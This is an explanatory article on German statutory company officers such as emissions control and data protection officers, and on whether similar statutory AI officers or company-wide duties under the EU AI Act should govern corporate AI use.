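# German mandated company safety officers (Betriebsbeauftragte) as a template for AI officers

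## How German company officers work and how one of them entered EU law

A company officer (*Betriebsbeauftragter*) is someone a German firm must by law appoint to advise on and monitor one kind of risk from inside the firm. There are officers for air pollution and noise, water, waste, major accidents, radiation, animal experiments and personal data. The firm chooses the officer and pays the salary, while the law sets the officer's tasks, access to management and protection from reprisal. The best known, the data protection officer (DPO), became part of EU law through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The DPO is now the usual comparison when people propose an "AI officer" for firms that build or use artificial intelligence.

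In the 1994 article *Der Betriebsbeauftragte für Umweltschutz*, Renken put the number of officers under the three main environmental statutes at roughly 3,500. A single employer may need several officers. In 1995, Caspar reviewed the rules for university hospitals in *Bestellung und Abberufung von Betriebsbeauftragten* and found separate duties to appoint officers for workplace safety, X-ray equipment, radioactive material, medical devices, waste, genetic engineering, animal experiments and data protection.

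### Why put the monitor inside the firm

Outside inspectors see only part of what happens at an industrial site. EU rules on industrial emissions cover about 13,000 plants and livestock farms in Germany, according to *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Umwelt, Klimaschutz, Naturschutz und nukleare Sicherheit* (2026), a Bundestag committee report on a reform bill. Under § 52a of the Federal Immission Control Act, *BImSchG* (2025), the authority must visit the riskiest of these sites at least once a year and the least risky at least once every three years. ("Immission" is the German legal term for pollution at the point where it reaches people and the environment.) Between visits, only people who work for the firm know which filter is overdue and what the engineers want to build next.

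Inspectors also tend to get involved late, when the firm has usually chosen a process and spent money on it before applying for a permit. Someone inside the firm can object while the process is still being designed.

The drawback is that officers depend for their income on the firm they monitor, and much of the statutory detail exists to manage that dependence. An inspecting authority gives orders, whereas Caspar describes the company officer as working mainly by building agreement.

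### From the Prussian mines to the 1990 reform

The idea of a company officer is older than environmental law. Caspar, following the legal scholar Eckard Rehbinder, traces it to the safety officer in the Prussian Mining Act of 1865. It first took hold in occupational safety law, and lawyers suggested extending it to pollution only around 1970.

The fullest early plan came in 1972, when Rehbinder, Burgbacher and Knieper published *Ein Betriebsbeauftragter für Umweltschutz?* ("A company officer for environmental protection?"). According to Renken, they started from the limits of external state control and proposed an officer who would organise the firm's self-monitoring to keep it within the law. The officer would also help develop cleaner processes and take part in investment decisions, including the choice of site for a new factory. For this to work, the officer had to rank directly below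 top management.

In their 1972 proposal, the three authors also wanted the officer to handle the firm's dealings with the environmental authorities and to be obliged to give them information. The officer would have had to report any serious breakdown that endangered health or the environment, even against management's will. The officer would also have been liable under civil and criminal law for the monitoring work.

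With the Federal Immission Control Act of 1974, Parliament adopted only the internal half of the role, creating an officer who advises and supports the firm. Similar officers for water and waste followed in 1976 and 1977. Practical experience reopened the debate in the 1980s. Nobody proposed abolishing the officers, but employers wanted to keep them as purely internal advisers, trade unions wanted a say in their work, and the authorities hoped to reduce their own workload by giving the officers some public duties.

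The 1990 amendment strengthened the emissions control officer's position inside the firm but again left out the outward duties. It gave the officer special protection from dismissal, modelled on that of works council members. It also widened the range of decisions on which the firm must hear the officer and required the firm to inform the works council about the appointment. In passages that Renken quotes, the drafters explained the dismissal rule by saying that fear of losing the job should not keep officers from doing it properly, and that operators should not be able to get rid of officers who had become inconvenient.

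### The emissions control officer today

The rules on the emissions control officer (*Immissionsschutzbeauftragter*) are in §§ 53 to 58 of the Act. The description below follows the wording of July 2023. Parliament has amended the Act since, including on 18 June 2026, but the large reform of that summer did not target these rules. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Neuregelungen zu Industrieemissionen*, announced a Bundestag vote on the reform for 9 July. The bill would insert a duty to run an environmental management system as a new § 58e, directly after the provisions on officers. The committee's version leaves the headings of those provisions unchanged. *Synopse BImSchG Artikel 1* (2025), an earlier comparison of the draft with existing law by the chambers of industry and commerce (IHK), also shows no changes to them.

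The operator, meaning the firm or person who runs the plant and remains legally responsible for it, must appoint the officer. Section 53 covers plants that need an emissions permit, if their kind or size makes an officer necessary because of what they emit, the technical difficulty of limiting those emissions, or products that pollute when used as intended. The environment ministry lists the plant types that meet this test in an ordinance. The authority can also order the operator of an unlisted plant to appoint an officer, even if the plant needs no permit.

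**Who may hold the post.** The operator appoints the officer in writing, sets out the tasks precisely and notifies the authority. The officer must have the necessary expertise (*Fachkunde*) and reliability (*Zuverlässigkeit*). If the authority learns of facts showing that the officer lacks either, it can demand a different one, so the state can reject the firm's choice but does not choose the officer itself. The operator must also provide the assistants, rooms, equipment and training the work requires. Caspar notes that firms usually pick someone already on the staff. *Betriebsbeauftragte* (2022), an overview by Bavaria's environment agency (Bayerisches Landesamt für Umwelt), explains that one person may hold more than one office; for example, an emissions control officer can also take on the waste officer's duties.

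**What the officer does.** Section 54 gives the officer tasks that are both rights and duties. The officer regularly checks the site, measures emissions, reports defects to the operator and suggests how to fix them. The officer also presses for cleaner processes and products, assesses the environmental effects of new ones, and tells the workforce about the harm the plant can cause. Once a year the officer reports to the operator on the measures taken and planned. Section 54 does not provide for sending a copy to the authority.

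An operator must obtain the officer's opinion before introducing a process or product, or deciding on an investment, if the decision could affect pollution. Under § 56, the opinion must come early enough to influence the decision and must reach the people making it. The operator therefore may not wait until contracts are signed to consult the officer, or leave the opinion with a middle manager.

Under Section 57, an officer who cannot agree with the plant manager may put proposals or objections directly to senior management if the officer considers the matter important enough to need its decision. Management may reject a measure the officer has proposed, but it must explain its reasons to the officer in full.

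**Protection.** The operator may not put the officer at a disadvantage for doing the job. If the officer is an employee, § 58 also bars dismissal unless the facts would justify dismissal for serious cause without notice. This protection against dismissal continues for a year after the officer leaves the post. The Federal Labour Court held in 2009, in a waste officer's case reproduced by the legal publisher Haufe, that it applies only if the officer was properly appointed. A written employment contract can contain the appointment.

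Section 58 protects the officer's employment but does not require serious cause to remove them from the role. An operator can therefore end the officer's role while keeping them employed, provided this is not a punishment for their work as officer. An outside consultant serving as officer is protected only by the ban on disadvantage.

§§ 53 to 58 also do not exempt the emissions control officer from management's instructions. The legislature could have included such an exemption, since it gave one to the animal welfare officer, as Caspar points out. The emissions control officer has no power over outsiders and no official authority, and acts for the operator rather than for the state. The operator owes its duties towards the officer to the state, so the officer cannot sue to make the authority enforce them. The officer can sue the operator, but Renken reports a view among legal commentators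 that such a suit succeeds only where the statutory duty is also part of the officer's contract.

### What the hazardous incident officer adds

The hazardous incident officer (*Störfallbeauftragter*) of §§ 58a to 58d deals with explosions, toxic releases and other accidents rather than everyday pollution. The duty to appoint one depends on the danger that a malfunction at the plant would pose to neighbours and the public. The emissions control officer's rules on expertise, resources, access to senior management and dismissal also apply to this officer.

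The additions reflect how fast accidents happen. The officer must immediately tell the operator about any malfunction that could endanger the public, document the steps taken in response and keep those records for at least five years. The officer must also report defects in fire protection immediately. The right to give an opinion also covers the planning of plant facilities and the introduction of new working methods and materials.

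The most unusual provision is section 58c(3), under which the operator may, but need not, give this officer the power to make decisions about ending a dangerous malfunction or limiting its effects. Only radiation protection law goes further, giving its officer stronger powers by statute.

### A disputed process at a chemical plant

Suppose a chemical firm wants to move one production line to a new solvent-based process. The emissions control officer thinks the planned exhaust treatment unit is too small. The plant manager thinks it is adequate and does not want to wait six months for a larger one.

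The firm must obtain the officer's opinion before it decides on the investment, and if the board must approve it, the opinion must go to the board. The officer writes that the firm should fit the larger unit. The plant manager may argue against this to the board but may not withhold the officer's opinion.

If talks between the two fail, the officer can ask to present the objection to senior management in person. The officer judges whether the matter is important enough, and the firm must already have arrangements for such a meeting. Senior management then decides, and the officer cannot veto the decision or stop the production line. Management can order the larger unit, postpone the project or approve the process as planned. If it approves the process as planned, it must give the officer a full explanation.

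The firm needs a permit under § 16 for a substantial change to the plant, and the authority examines the process independently. But under § 56 the officer's opinion goes to the decision-makers inside the firm, and nothing in §§ 53 to 58 requires it to be included in the permit file. The authority could still learn of the opinion later, because it may demand documents it needs for supervision and may require the operator to bring the officer to an inspection. The officer would have dealt with the authority from the start under the 1972 proposal, but has neither a duty nor a special right under the present Act to take the dispute there. Since 2023, Germany's general whistleblower law has protected employees who report certain legal violations to outside bodies, but a process that is dirtier than necessary might not be illegal.

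If the solvent is also highly flammable, the firm needs the hazardous incident officer's opinion too. If vapour escapes during a trial run, that officer must tell the operator at once, but can order the line shut down only if the operator has already delegated that power.

The board cannot dismiss an employed emissions control officer because of the objection. It could appoint someone else to the post, but it would have to notify the authority and inform the works council, and the former officer would stay protected from dismissal for a year.

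### The data protection officer, from German law to the GDPR

The data protection officer comes from a separate statute, the Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG) of 1977. A private firm had to appoint one if it regularly employed at least five people to process personal data by automated means, or at least twenty to process it manually. The officer had to ensure that the firm complied with the Act. Officers answered directly to the owner or the board, could not be instructed on how to apply their professional knowledge, and could turn to the supervisory authority when in doubt.

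The emissions control officer is three years older than the data protection officer and closely resembles it, but was not necessarily its source. Both belong to a type of officer that German safety law had used for a century. The route into EU law starts with the 1977 Act.

The data protection officer (DPO) first entered EU law through an optional exemption in Directive 95/46/EC of 1995. The directive generally required firms to notify a public authority before they processed personal data automatically, but Article 18(2) allowed member states to simplify or waive this notification for firms that appointed a "personal data protection official". The official had to ensure independently that the firm applied the national rules, and had to keep a register of its processing. A 2001 regulation made a DPO compulsory for the EU's own institutions.

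The GDPR's negotiators disagreed about which firms should need a data protection officer. The European Commission's 2012 draft set the threshold at 250 employees. The European Parliament wanted to base it instead on whether a firm processed the data of 5,000 people in a year. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, wanted to leave the requirement to national law.

Under Article 37 of the final 2016 text, public authorities (except courts acting as courts) must appoint a DPO. Organisations must also appoint one if their core activities involve monitoring people regularly and systematically on a large scale, or processing sensitive data or criminal records on a large scale. The article sets no numerical threshold. The DPO must have expert knowledge of data protection and can be an employee or an outside contractor.

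Article 38 requires the organisation to involve the DPO in good time in all data protection matters and to provide resources. The organisation may not instruct the DPO on how to carry out the tasks, or dismiss or penalise the DPO for performing them. The DPO reports directly to the highest level of management and may have other duties, provided they create no conflict of interest. Under Article 39, the DPO advises the organisation and its staff, monitors compliance, gives advice on impact assessments for high-risk processing when asked, cooperates with the supervisory authority and serves as its contact point.

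Article 37(4) lets member states require DPOs more widely, and Germany does. Section 38 BDSG, which the government plans to repeal, requires a DPO in firms that regularly have at least 20 people working on automated processing. Smaller firms also need one if their processing requires an impact assessment, or if they handle data commercially in order to pass it on or for market research. Where a DPO is compulsory, the firm needs serious cause to remove the DPO from the post or to end the employment of a DPO who is an employee. The protection from dismissal lasts for a year after the DPO leaves the post.

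This extra protection has survived a challenge. A head of legal affairs who lost her job in July 2018 argued that her position as DPO ruled out any ordinary dismissal (Gesetze Bayern, 2020). The dispute reached the EU's Court of Justice as the *Leistritz* case. In 2022 the court held that member states may protect DPOs more strongly than the GDPR does, as long as the protection does not defeat the regulation's aims, for instance by keeping a DPO who is no longer qualified in office.

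| | Emissions control officer | Hazardous incident officer | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Type or size of plant, because of its emissions or products; order by the authority | Danger to the public if the plant malfunctions; order by the authority | Public bodies; large-scale monitoring or sensitive data; in Germany also 20 people in automated processing |
| Tasks | Advise, monitor, promote cleaner processes, report yearly | Advise, monitor, improve safety, report malfunctions at once, report yearly | Advise, monitor, assist with impact assessments |
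| Instructions | No express freedom from them | No express freedom from them | None allowed on the performance of the tasks |
| Access | To senior management after disagreement with the plant manager; reasons owed for a refusal | Same | Direct reporting to the highest level of management |
| Protection | No disadvantage; dismissal of employees only for serious cause, including one year after removal | Same | No dismissal or penalty for doing the job; in Germany, serious cause for removal and dismissal where the appointment is compulsory |
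| Contact with the authority | Attends inspections if the authority asks | Attends inspections if the authority asks | Cooperates, acts as contact point, may consult |

The GDPR kept the German DPO's freedom from instructions, direct reporting line to top management, and combination of advising with checking. It dropped the headcount threshold and did not adopt Germany's special dismissal protection. It also moved the register of processing from the officer to the organisation. Another important change was to the officer's duty. The officers of 1977 and 1995 had to *ensure* compliance, while the GDPR's DPO *monitors* it and the organisation remains responsible for it.

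The main addition is the DPO's formal role as the authority's contact point, which brings the DPO closer to the outward-facing officer of 1972 than the emissions control officer has ever been. Unlike § 57 of the older environmental law, the GDPR does not require management to explain a refusal. Europe's data protection authorities have only recommended, in guidelines from 2017, that organisations record why they did not follow the DPO's advice.

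The penalties also differ. An organisation that breaches Articles 37 to 39 risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The list of offences in § 62 *BImSchG* covers an operator who fails to bring the officer to an inspection when the authority asks, but not one who never appointed an officer.

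## The case for a legally required AI officer

Most firms can choose whether to appoint someone internally to oversee their use of artificial intelligence. Supporters of a mandatory AI officer want the law to require a named person who oversees the firm's AI compliance and risk, as German law already does for pollution and personal data. Executives who promote AI sometimes have the same title but do a different job.

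### What supporters expect from the officer

Part of the argument for requiring AI officers is that, like emissions control officers, they can object from inside a firm before it has committed itself. The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), a business district with its own data protection law, applies this idea in its rules. DIFC (2024) explained in an entry for an international privacy award that, before a system goes live, a firm must determine whether the system's data processing is high-risk and, if it is, appoint an officer.

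Supporters also want people outside the firm to have someone to turn to. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative peer who has twice introduced an AI bill in the UK Parliament, regularly uses the example of job applicants. In Hansard's *Second Reading* (2024), he asked where applicants should go if an AI system wrongly keeps them off a shortlist, and pointed out that they often do not know AI was involved.

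Some technology firms have voluntarily appointed "ethics leads". NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur (2023) argue in *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* that such a firm can still rewrite its ethics guidelines, ignore outside ones or make the ethics lead redundant. They add that the corporate form exists to limit personal liability, so rules aimed only at companies may leave no individual answerable for harm. A statutory officer would help with both problems, but only if the statute protects the officer from dismissal and makes the officer personally responsible to some degree, which not every proposal does.

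There is a little practical evidence that the work needs its own person. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (Huijts and Suilen, 2025) describes a six-month pilot of an AI platform with 300 users at Fontys ICT, part of a Dutch university of applied sciences. Someone had to decide which AI models to admit and on what conditions, oversee the legal and ethical risks, and control spending. Huijts and Suilen, who built the platform, concluded that existing roles could not absorb this work and recommended a formal AI officer, who could be one person or a team. Their own assessment of a single pilot supports the view that someone must do the work, but a university can create such a post without a law. The Fontys officer would also set policy and steer budgets, which is closer to managing AI than to monitoring it.

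### Four proposals and a rule in force

*Big Data* (2013), by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier, proposed a profession of "algorithmists", some of them outside auditors and others employees. The internal algorithmist would check a firm's analyses before the firm relied on them, and would be the first contact for anyone who felt harmed by the firm's predictions. To show that employees can review their employer impartially, Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier pointed to Germany's data protection officers. They hoped the new profession would head off heavier regulation, so they were not asking for a legal duty.

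Germany's Data Ethics Commission (Datenethikkommission), an expert body that advised the federal government, called for a legally required AI officer in 2019. It argued that, by analogy with the DPO, companies and public authorities that operate critical algorithmic systems should have to name a contact person (*Ansprechpartner*) who would be available to the authorities and required to cooperate with them. The recommendation does not mention expertise, independence, access to management or protection from dismissal. It covers contact with the authorities, the half of the role that Parliament left out when it created the emissions control officer.

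NiFhaolain and colleagues go much further and propose a licensed profession, provisionally called AI Architects, modelled on doctors, engineers and lawyers. They mention neither the DPO nor the German company officers. Legislation would require an AI Architect to sign off certain AI systems during development and deployment. A regulatory body would set the qualifications and discipline members, and a court could strike the worst offenders off the register. People harmed by an AI Architect could sue for negligence, and professional insurance would cover the damages.

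The AI Architect's duty to the public would outrank the duty to the employer, as it does for an in-house solicitor. An employer who fired an AI Architect for an unpopular decision could face a wrongful dismissal claim. The required signature would also give the AI Architect something close to a veto, which no German emissions control officer has.

To support the analogy, NiFhaolain and colleagues reviewed the 229 regulated professions that an EU database lists for Ireland. Indemnity insurance is mandatory in 69 of them, all in fields where mistakes can damage people's health, safety or rights. AI can do the same kinds of damage, so the comparison is fair, but it does not show that licensing prevents harm or establish what the signature would certify. Medical licensing relies on an established body of practice, while the future regulator would still have to decide what an AI Architect must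 know and which tasks to reserve for the profession.

Lord Holmes's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill*, introduced in the UK Parliament in November 2023, would reach the most firms. Clause 4 would require ministers to make regulations obliging "any business which develops, deploys or uses AI" to have a designated AI officer. The officer would have to "ensure the safe, ethical, unbiased and non-discriminatory use of AI" and, so far as reasonably practicable, ensure that the data the business uses in AI is unbiased. Companies would also have to include the officer's name and activities in their reporting under the Companies Act.

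Clause 4 refers to neither the DPO nor the German officers, and it gives the AI officer no independence, access to the board or protection. Yet it requires the officer to *ensure* a result that only management can bring about, a duty that the GDPR removed from the DPO. The clause is also very broad, since a shop that uses a chatbot "uses AI". Holmes told the Lords that he meant a role rather than a person, and that a start-up would not need to assign an employee to it full-time.

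The bill has not become law. Holmes recounts in *Proposed AI Bill scuppered by general election* that it passed all its stages in the Lords and then fell because of the 2024 election. He reintroduced it on 4 March 2025, but Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2025) lists nothing after the first reading that day. It appears to have lapsed when a new session of Parliament opened in May 2026.

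Holmes again called for AI officers across business in a debate the following month (Hansard, 2026). The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied that existing regulators know their sectors and should oversee most AI at the point of use. Holmes asked what would happen in a field with no competent regulator, which is where an officer inside the firm would matter most. Lord Young of Acton warned that more red tape would favour large companies with compliance departments over start-ups.

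The DIFC's rule is already in force. Under Regulation 10 of its data protection regulations, which DIFC (2023) sets out, nobody may use or offer an autonomous or semi-autonomous system for certain high-risk processing of personal data unless four conditions hold:

- The data protection commissioner has set audit and certification requirements for such systems.
- The system meets them.
- The system processes personal data only for purposes that people have defined or approved.
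- The firm that uses or runs the system has appointed an Autonomous Systems Officer.

This officer must have "the same or substantially similar competencies, status, role and task" as a DPO. The regulation uses the DPO as a model because it borrows concepts from British and EU data protection law, as Mayer Brown (2026) points out. Noqta's *Dubai's DIFC Tightens AI Data Rules as Regulation 10 Enters Full Enforcement* (2026) puts fines at $25,000 or more per violation. But the rule applies only to systems that process personal data, so software that controls a crane could fall outside it.

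The algorithmists, the German contact person and the Dubai officer are all modelled on the DPO. None of the five schemes mentions Germany's environmental officers, and none explicitly states the environmental rule that management must explain why it rejects the officer's advice. German firms and training providers already use the title *KI-Beauftragter* ("AI officer"), which sounds like one of the statutory offices. The title alone gives its holder no special protection, because the EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation on AI systems, does not create such a post.

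### Should the DPO take the job?

European firms that want an AI officer therefore have to decide for themselves whom to appoint. In May 2026 the European Federation of Data Protection Officers (EFDPO) published *AI Officer and DPO*, a paper on this question by Vladan Rámiš and František Nonnemann, who lead a Czech data protection association. It begins by distinguishing two roles that share the job title "AI officer": one promotes AI and wants departments to adopt it quickly, while the other checks that they use it lawfully and responsibly. Someone who did both would be reviewing their own decisions, so Rámiš and Nonnemann would appoint an "AI evangelist" and a separate governance officer.

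Pollicino (2026), in *European legislation and professions*, sees the AI officer as "a guarantor and an enabler" who helps to choose models and allocate investment. He argues that the AI Act treats risk management as a continuous process, so an officer who only checks systems afterwards comes too late. He is right about the timing, but an officer can, like the emissions control officer, be involved early without making the decision.

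Rámiš and Nonnemann consider the DPO the natural candidate for the governance post. They argue that most organisations cannot afford a full-time AI governance officer and may not need one. The GDPR already guarantees the DPO independence and access, and the DPO usually knows the firm's processes well. DPOs are also used to judging risk from the standpoint of the people affected, as the AI Act requires, rather than from the firm's. The law allows one person to hold both posts as long as the DPO's extra duties create no conflict of interest.

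A rival federation, the Confederation of European Data Protection Organisations (CEDPO), had reached a different conclusion while the AI Act was still a draft. Its *Opinion on the potential impact of the EU's proposed Artificial Intelligence Act* recommended that DPOs stick to data protection law. It asked legislators to consider a separate AI officer and to specify which organisations would need one. CEDPO cautioned that if the DPO handled the parts of the AI Act that concern personal data and the AI officer handled the rest, the two could confuse, contradict or duplicate each other.

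CEDPO is cautious partly because of workload. It already considered the DPO's job busy and demanding, and expected AI to make impact assessments harder because the DPO would have to work out what a vendor's technical information means for the firm's own use. Rámiš and Nonnemann accept that some DPOs will lack the capacity. The cost constraint they cite makes this worse, since a firm that cannot pay for an AI governance officer is unlikely to hire someone to take over the DPO's other work.

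Technical knowledge is a bigger obstacle. Rámiš and Nonnemann themselves write that the AI role requires knowledge of training and test data, bias and opaque models on top of what a DPO knows. The foreword to a study by Bertelsmann Stiftung (2018) warned that software can process data lawfully and still draw poor conclusions from it. The Datenethikkommission pointed out that algorithmic systems can harm people's property or physical safety without using any personal data.

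The DIFC has moved in the same direction. It modelled its officer on the DPO in 2023, then proposed in mid-2026 that the officer should also have regulatory, technical and organisational expertise in governing and certifying AI systems. The law firm Hadef & Partners advises companies not to assume that their DPO would qualify. The consultation on the change closed on 18 July 2026.

The ban on conflicts of interest limits what a DPO could do in the combined role. A DPO may advise on an AI system, but one who decides which personal data it uses will later have to review that decision. CEDPO cited fines that the Berlin and Belgian data protection authorities imposed on organisations for giving DPOs conflicting duties. Rámiš and Nonnemann agree that DPOs must not make such decisions, but they expect the AI governance officer to manage compliance for high-risk systems, and that work can easily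 turn into deciding how the firm uses them.

A data protection officer (DPO) who takes on AI duties might also have less protection than DPOs usually have. The GDPR protects DPOs from penalties only for performing their DPO tasks, and advising on an AI system that uses no personal data may not be one of those tasks. Germany's stronger protection against dismissal applies whatever the dispute is about, but only to DPOs whom companies are legally required to appoint.

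Both federations have a professional stake. EFDPO's proposal would bring DPOs more work and influence, while CEDPO's would spare them duties for which they could be blamed. Rámiš and Nonnemann's concessions about capacity and technical skills therefore carry more weight than their general enthusiasm for the DPO. Their solution suits a small firm whose AI mostly handles personal data, if the firm gives the DPO more time and technical help. It makes much less sense for a manufacturer whose AI controls machinery.

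### A CV-screening system, from purchase to complaint

Suppose an employer receives 10,000 job applications a year, and the head of HR wants to buy software that ranks CVs. Suppose also that the law requires the firm to have an AI officer with the same position as a data protection officer (DPO). Applicants could contact the AI officer directly, as people can contact a DPO about their data.

HR brings in the officer before signing a contract. The officer asks the vendor what data it used to train the system and how often the system makes mistakes with different groups of applicants. The Datenethikkommission wanted operators to publish such figures in their risk assessments. The vendor has only an overall error rate, so the officer asks for a trial on old applications.

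The trial includes 100 men and 100 women whom the firm's recruiters had judged suitable. The software rejects 10 of the men and 25 of the women. Someone who looked only at its overall error rate for suitable candidates, 17.5 percent, would miss that it wrongly rejects women two and a half times as often as men. The real gap could be larger, because the test leaves out any good female candidates whom the recruiters overlooked.

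The officer advises against the purchase unless the vendor fixes the problem and a recruiter reads every CV the software would reject. The head of HR objects that this would use up most of the time the software is meant to save. The officer takes the dispute to the board, which can buy the system anyway. Under rules copied from the GDPR, the board would not have to give the officer its reasons.

The vendor narrows the gap, and the board buys the system on condition that recruiters check the rejections. HR asks the officer to set the score below which the software rejects applicants. The officer declines, because someone who sets the threshold cannot independently judge its effects. Instead, the officer trains the recruiters, repeats the trial after each software update and compares how many applicants from different groups reach the shortlist each quarter.

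After one update, the share of applicants over 50 who reach the shortlist falls from 30 to 18 percent. The officer looks for an innocent explanation, such as a change in the jobs on offer, and finds none. The officer recommends returning to the previous version and informs the board when HR hesitates, but has no power to switch the system off.

A rejected applicant aged 54 complains to the officer, whose contact details are in the job advertisement. The officer finds the applicant's score, the software version that produced it and the name of the recruiter who confirmed the rejection. The records show that this recruiter confirmed 300 rejections in an hour, or one every 12 seconds. The officer advises HR to reconsider everyone that version rejected, and tells the board that no one is really checking the software's rejections.

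The officer can explain to the applicant how the process worked but cannot award the job or compensation. If the applicant complains to the authority, the officer answers the authority's questions. Under the DIFC's rules, the applicant could also ask the firm for its assessment of the risk of bias and challenge the outcome through a formal complaint.

The other proposals would give the officer a different role in these events. The Datenethikkommission's contact person might not hear of the system until the authority called. An AI Architect could have blocked the system by refusing to sign, but one who signed would have to defend that decision before a professional body. Under Lord Holmes's bill, the officer would be responsible for ensuring the system was unbiased, even if the board had ignored the officer's advice.

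## The case for company-wide duties and risk functions instead of one officer

In the recruitment example, the board decided whether to buy the software and HR decided how to run it, while the officer could only advise them. This is a reason to leave officers out of the law and put the duties on the company, whose managers can fix a faulty system. A separate objection, from researchers who study the developers of the most powerful models, is that one officer is too few, because someone else has to check the officer's work.

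### What the AI Act requires instead of an officer

A duty on the company makes it clear who must act. If the law also names an officer, managers may treat AI as that person's business and stop asking questions themselves. Companies also differ too much for the law to prescribe one structure. A hospital with forty AI systems needs trained people on the wards who can overrule the systems, while a translation agency may need only an afternoon of training. A legislature can regulate both by setting out what has to happen and letting each company decide who does it.

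The EU took this route in the AI Act, which does not create an AI officer. Non-EU providers of high-risk systems must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, but that representative keeps documents and answers the authorities' questions and does not monitor the company.

Article 4 of the Act does not require companies to appoint an AI officer, though people who believe the Act does usually have this article in mind. It covers AI literacy, meaning the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly and recognise its risks. It applies to providers, who develop AI systems or place them on the market, and to deployers, who use them professionally. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers from May 2025, states that "no specific governance structure is mandated". The law firm Härting recommends appointing an AI officer but acknowledges that the law does not require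 one.

When the Commission gave that answer, Article 4 was stricter and required companies to take measures to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act to remove this duty from companies and have itself and the member states promote literacy instead. The final amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, kept a weaker duty. Companies must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee any person's level of knowledge. Since the stricter duty did not require an officer, the weaker one does not either.

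Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores people's credit, to have a quality management system set down in written policies, procedures and instructions. It must have thirteen elements, including testing, data management and the reporting of serious incidents. The last is an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for each of the other elements. The provider may spread these responsibilities across a dozen people or give most of them to one. Article 17 does not require any of these people to be independent, and it does not protect them from dismissal.

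Under Article 26, deployers of high-risk systems must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The provider must design the system so that these people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. An overseer therefore has a power to stop operations that the emissions control officer lacks, though only over a particular system. Article 26 expressly leaves deployers free to organise their own resources for the task.

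The recruiter who confirmed a rejection every 12 seconds would be an overseer of this kind. The employer would have to answer to the authority for how it had chosen, trained and supported that person. The employer would also have to monitor the system in use, and suspend it if there was reason to think it posed a risk to applicants' rights. But the Act does not require anyone to review all the firm's systems or take a disagreement to the board, as the officer did.

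Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they use it. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. An ordinary private employer that buys CV-ranking software has no such duty.

Article 27 gives the DPO no formal role. But the GDPR requires a company that has a DPO to seek the DPO's advice on a data protection impact assessment, and the amended Article 27 lets deployers refer to that assessment or copy parts of it into the one Article 27 requires. The DPO's work could therefore make up much of that second assessment.

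| | Who must act | Main change in 2026 | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4, literacy | Providers and deployers of any AI system | No level of literacy to ensure | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 17, quality management | Providers of high-risk systems | Simplified compliance for more small and medium-sized firms | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
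| Article 26, oversight | Deployers of high-risk systems | None | Same |
| Article 27, rights assessment | Public bodies and some private deployers | May draw on the data protection assessment | 2 December 2027 |

The Omnibus also moved machinery into the group of products that the AI Act mostly leaves to sector-specific law. Articles 17 and 26 will therefore not apply directly to an AI system that counts as high-risk only because it is a safety component of a machine. This affects factories, where a German lawyer would most expect to find a company officer. The European Parliament and Council expect sector law to adopt equivalents of Articles 8 to 15, which cover the design of the system, but do not mention equivalents of the organisational duties.

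### Germany cuts back its own officers

A legislature can hold the company responsible and also require an officer, as German environmental law does. Whether an officer is worth requiring depends on how much the role adds relative to its cost, and the German government increasingly thinks that for smaller firms it does not add enough.

The German system of mandated company officers began with workplace safety officers (*Sicherheitsbeauftragte*). These are ordinary employees who, alongside their normal work, check that protective equipment is in place and that colleagues use it. Their position is much more modest than the emissions control officer's, and they have no right of access to senior management. BG BAU, the accident insurer for the construction industry, describes the role as honorary.

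Until May 2026, firms with more than 20 employees had to appoint at least one safety officer. *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/2748 zu Notfallverfahren* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), an act mainly about gas appliances and protective equipment, raised the threshold to 50 employees from 29 May. Firms with 21 to 49 employees still need a safety officer if their own risk assessment finds a special danger to life and health. Without such a danger, one officer is enough for any firm with fewer than 250 employees. The act also made it a regulatory offence not to appoint a required officer.

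Germany's federal government expects about 123,000 fewer safety officers as a result (Bundesregierung, 2026). In the same report on cutting bureaucracy, it estimates that businesses will save at least €135 million a year. That figure covers a wider package, which also relaxes rules on written forms and on work in compressed air. Even if all the savings came from having fewer officers, they would amount to about €1,100 a year for each officer cut.

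Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many accidents these officers prevented, and the savings figure does not include accidents. VDSI (2025), an association of workplace safety professionals, objected that the government should not ignore the officers' preventive effect. The employers' confederation BDA emphasised in its *Positionspapier zur geplanten Begrenzung der Verpflichtung zur Bestellung eines Sicherheitsbeauftragten für KMU* (2026) that safety officers take on none of the employer's duties. If so, a firm that drops its officer is still just as responsible for safety but has one fewer person looking for hazards.

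The dispute over DPOs centres on the same issue. On 4 December 2025 the chancellor and the heads of the state governments decided to abolish Germany's own duty to appoint a DPO in private firms and rely on the GDPR alone. A typical engineering firm with 100 office staff would no longer need a DPO, because the GDPR's test does not depend on headcount. Section 38 BDSG contains the German duty to appoint a DPO and the special dismissal protection for DPOs in private firms, so repealing the whole section would remove both.

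The decision is a political agreement, and only parliament can repeal the section. The Bundesrat's bill, *Entwurf eines ... Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes (BDSG)* (2026), which reached the Bundestag on 26 August, would reorganise the supervisory authorities but would not change the duty to appoint a DPO. In its response, the federal government promised its own proposal on supervision but did not mention DPOs.

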